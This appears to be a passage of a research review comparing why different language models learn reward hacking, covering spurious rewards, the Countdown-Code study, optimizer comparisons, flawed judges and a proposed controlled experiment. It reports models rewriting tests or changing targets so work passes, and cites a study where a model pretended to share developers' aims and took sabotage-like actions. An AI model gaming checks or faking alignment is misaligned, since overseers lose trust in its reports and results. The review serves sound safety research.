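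### Random rewards and the starting model

The best-known evidence that the starting model matters comes from a University of Washington group. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train several models on mathematics problems, keeping everything the same except the reward. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong one added 24.1 points, and assigning rewards by the equivalent of a coin toss added 21.4.

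Meta's Llama 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2 models gained little from wrong or random rewards, and some got worse. The researchers traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 61 per cent of those answers right, and at most 35 per cent of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 95 per cent of its answers.

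The same habit hurt other models. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers but was right about half as often with code as without it. In a test that involved no training, the researchers also made each model begin its answers with a statement that it would use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 22.

It is still unclear why a random reward has any consistent effect, since its upward and downward pushes on a token should cancel out. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clip. With a clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but downward pushes have no effect once it has fallen to 0.72. Tokens that the model already favours therefore tend to gain. When the researchers removed the clip, the results varied at random from run to run.

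Other papers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes Qwen's gains to test problems in its pretraining data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave Qwen stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

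These explanations differ on the mechanism, but in most of them the cause is what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports this with a more tightly controlled experiment. It trained two versions of OLMo 2, one saved at the end of its main pretraining and the other after about 0.1 per cent more text. Both received the same written answers and the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed.

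### One loophole and eight models

Those experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, not cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common-cause argument more closely. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and they submitted the answer as a program along with the file that tested it. A model could therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it could reach, or rewrite the test to accept anything.

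The researchers trained eight models with GRPO on this task. Only two, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60 per cent of puzzles. The other six got better at solving the puzzles without cheating, although they had the same optimizer, environment and loophole.

The researchers then took the models that had not learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but about 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. This was enough to make two more Qwen models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheat on over 96 per cent of puzzles in the final evaluation, though Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated.

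Llama models are also susceptible. In a further test, the researchers used 2,000 examples and made between 5 and 20 per cent of them dishonest. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 per cent at every percentage tested. Size, family and data all seem to matter, but eight models are too few to separate their effects.

The kind of cheating also depended on the earlier training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not been trained on o4-mini's solutions, always cheated by changing the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks.

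### Changing only the optimizer

Controlled comparisons of optimizers on an exploitable task are rare. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO, DAPO and an older method, RLOO, on Qwen models that answer questions about images. The deliberately absurd reward gave +5 for one exact sentence refusing to answer and −1 for anything else.

A judge model classed 48 to 53 per cent of answers as reward hacking after GRPO training, depending on the model's size, and 67 to 68 per cent after RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter model to 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter one. So the optimizer makes a difference, but the ranking changes with model size, since DAPO was much worse than GRPO on the smallest model and about as good on the largest.

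RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one answer out of eight includes the magic sentence, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it 2.65. Yao and colleagues think this difference is why GRPO was more resistant to the exploit. The smaller advantage may also mean that GRPO learned more slowly, in which case longer training could narrow the gap. Comparing the methods at equal reward, as well as after equal training, would help settle this.

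Changing the reward also had a large effect. In a separate test, still with the smallest model, rewarding the content of the answer as well as its form lowered the hacking rate from 42.6 to 25.5 per cent. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a Qwen model to exploit a loophole with RLOO and then with GRPO, and found the same pattern of cheating in both. However, that study was designed to test a detector, not to compare cheating rates.

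Neither study included PPO, so they don't show whether replacing it with GRPO made models cheat more. Both also used Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found that, of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. When such a study finds that GRPO encourages cheating, the cause may be GRPO or something about Qwen.

The evidence is somewhat better on the drift penalty, which developers in both China and the West dropped in 2025. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained without one cheated 49.8 per cent of the time under its training prompt. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating but also prevented most of the useful learning, leaving accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. Dropping the penalty may well have made cheating easier to learn.

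### Flaws that graders share

Language models used as judges share flaws across countries. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers submitted a single symbol, or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:", in place of an answer. Llama-3-70B, an American open model, accepted these empty answers 80.6 per cent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese one, accepted them 66.8 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 14.6 per cent and its o1 accepted 6.0 per cent.

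Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. According to a study in the same review, a panel of nine leading judges provides only about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the correlation ρ would be about 0.44, using the usual formula for the effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Replacing an American judge with a Chinese one may therefore remove fewer blind spots than a developer would hope.

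Public training data for coding models also contains shared flaws. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined recorded solutions that had passed their tests and been used by researchers to train an open coding model. It compared 873 solutions with the official fixes by running both, and AI reviewers judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong. One detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. In a second public collection, the figure was 5.4 per cent. Anyone can download these solutions, so Chinese and Western models trained on them could learn the same trick.

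But a flawed test doesn't always teach a model to cheat. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky tests raised training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2 points. So the premise about shared graders is partly true, but it has to be shown separately for each flaw, along with evidence that models learn to exploit that flaw.

### What training adds after the exploit

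Two models that learn the same exploit can still behave differently. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments, where it learned to use those cheats. According to Thaman's summary, the model's behaviour also got worse elsewhere, and in some evaluations it pretended to share its developers' aims or took actions that resembled sabotage.

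Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still behaved badly when it worked with tools. More varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage and deception.

Two developers could therefore use the same optimizer on the same leaky environment and release models with quite different failures because one had worded its training prompt differently. Developers seldom publish such details. The study also gave the model knowledge of the exploits in advance, so it is better evidence about the effects of cheating than about how models discover it.

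### Rival explanations

If the optimizer isn't the main cause of the resemblance, something else must explain it. The other possible causes can all operate at once, but we would expect different results from each.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared optimizer | Models trained with GRPO fail alike even when they have different starting models and data, and changing the optimizer changes the failures. |
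| Shared environments | Both models exploit the same gap in the same kind of task, and the resemblance is strongest between developers who trained on the same environments. |
| Distillation | A model's failures resemble those of its particular teacher, and the resemblance appears after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. |
| Overlapping pretraining text | The resemblance is already present in the base models. |
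| Task difficulty | Unrelated models fail on the same tasks, and the overlap shrinks when researchers compare tasks of equal difficulty. |

Distillation has the most direct experimental support. *Countdown-Code* found that fewer than 200 dishonest solutions from an American model were enough to prepare two Chinese models to cheat, and at least one of the Chinese models used the same trick as the American one. But the cheating stayed near zero until reinforcement learning began, so a developer who checked the model right after fine-tuning would have missed it. The tests of three Western open models before and after each training stage found that most of their sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning.

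Xiaomi and Alibaba both saw models search for official fixes during training. Shared environments could explain this similarity, but a shared starting model could explain it just as well, since both companies were training Qwen models.

The influence of pretraining text is harder to test because developers rarely publish it. *Spurious Rewards* found that models within a family responded alike to each reward, and attributed this to similar pretraining data. Chinese and Western developers also collect text from the same public web, including pages written by earlier chatbots. The prediction about base models is hard to test on cheating, because a base model may be too unreliable with tools to reach an exploit.

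### When two models fail on the same tasks

Suppose two models each cheat on 20 per cent of tasks. If their cheating is independent, both will cheat on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of them. If evaluators instead find both cheating on 15 per cent, the correlation is

(0.15 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.69.

Difficulty alone could produce part of this overlap. Suppose 40 per cent of the tasks are hard, and each model cheats on half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. Each model still cheats on 20 per cent of all tasks. Even if the models cheat independently of each other on the hard tasks, both will cheat on 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of all tasks, for a correlation of 0.38. Only the remaining five percentage points need another explanation. If all the cheating instead fell on the hardest quarter of the tasks, and each model cheated on 80 per cent of those, difficulty would produce an overlap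 of 16 per cent and no other explanation would be needed.

In Gui's results on ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash had marks for the same four tasks and no others. If each model had picked four tasks at random, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 210. The most likely explanation is the tasks themselves, since at least six of the eight Chinese models had marks for each of those four. Claude had only one mark, which is too few for a comparison between countries.

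Difficulty ratings may not be enough to correct for this. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had an AI attacker look for wrong fixes that would pass the tests. He then found that 134 public submissions to the benchmark passed the tasks with such loopholes, on average, 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Most of the gap arose because some of the other tasks were close to impossible to pass by any means, so the full gap is not evidence of cheating. A smaller effect remained after Rajan allowed for that.

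Language models often make the same ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, random choices among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

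Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). After adjusting for the agreement expected from each model's accuracy, they found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. One possible reason is that misleading questions and questions with a faulty answer key make up a disproportionate share of those that capable models still get wrong. If so, Chinese and Western models would fail more alike as they improved, whatever optimizers their developers used.

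These overall results combine all pairs of models, so they don't show whether a Chinese and a Western model share more errors than two Western ones. *Artificial Hivemind*, which comes closer to that comparison, found that models from different companies, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. But similar wording is not a failure in itself, and none of the three studies measured cheating.

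### An experiment to separate the causes

A better test would be to train many small models while varying one factor at a time. It could use four starting models (two Chinese and two Western), three optimizers (PPO, GRPO and CISPO) and two versions of the same coding environment, one with a loophole and one without. Running each of the 24 combinations ten times, to allow for chance, would take 240 runs.

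This project is large but realistic. *SimHack* (2026) has already recorded ten GRPO runs for each model on programming problems where a model can write code that fits only the visible examples. For another loophole, which lets the model rewrite the tests, it covers 31 settings that vary the learning rate, the number of answers per question, the strength of the drift penalty and other factors. All its runs use GRPO, so it can't compare optimizers, but it shows that researchers can repeat such training often enough to measure the variation between runs.

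The researchers would need to tune each optimizer separately, since DeepSeek's comparison showed that one badly chosen setting can make PPO look much worse than GRPO. They would then put every trained model in a sealed environment with no answers to find, and record which tasks it tried to cheat on. In further runs, they could add fine-tuning on solutions from a Chinese or an American teacher model to measure the effect of distillation.

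If the shared optimizer causes the resemblance, a Qwen model and a Llama model trained with GRPO should cheat on more of the same tasks than a GRPO-trained Qwen and a PPO-trained Llama. Copies of Qwen trained with different optimizers should resemble one another more than they resemble Llama if the starting model is the cause. The existing evidence suggests that the starting model matters more. In *Countdown-Code*, changing the starting model moved the cheating rate from almost nothing to about 60 per cent, whereas the optimizers that Yao and colleagues compared differed by about 22 points at most. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks.

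The experiment's results might not hold for commercial models, which are far larger and train on many environments at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run a version of it on their own models and report how the cheating changed when they replaced the optimizer, without publishing their training recipes.
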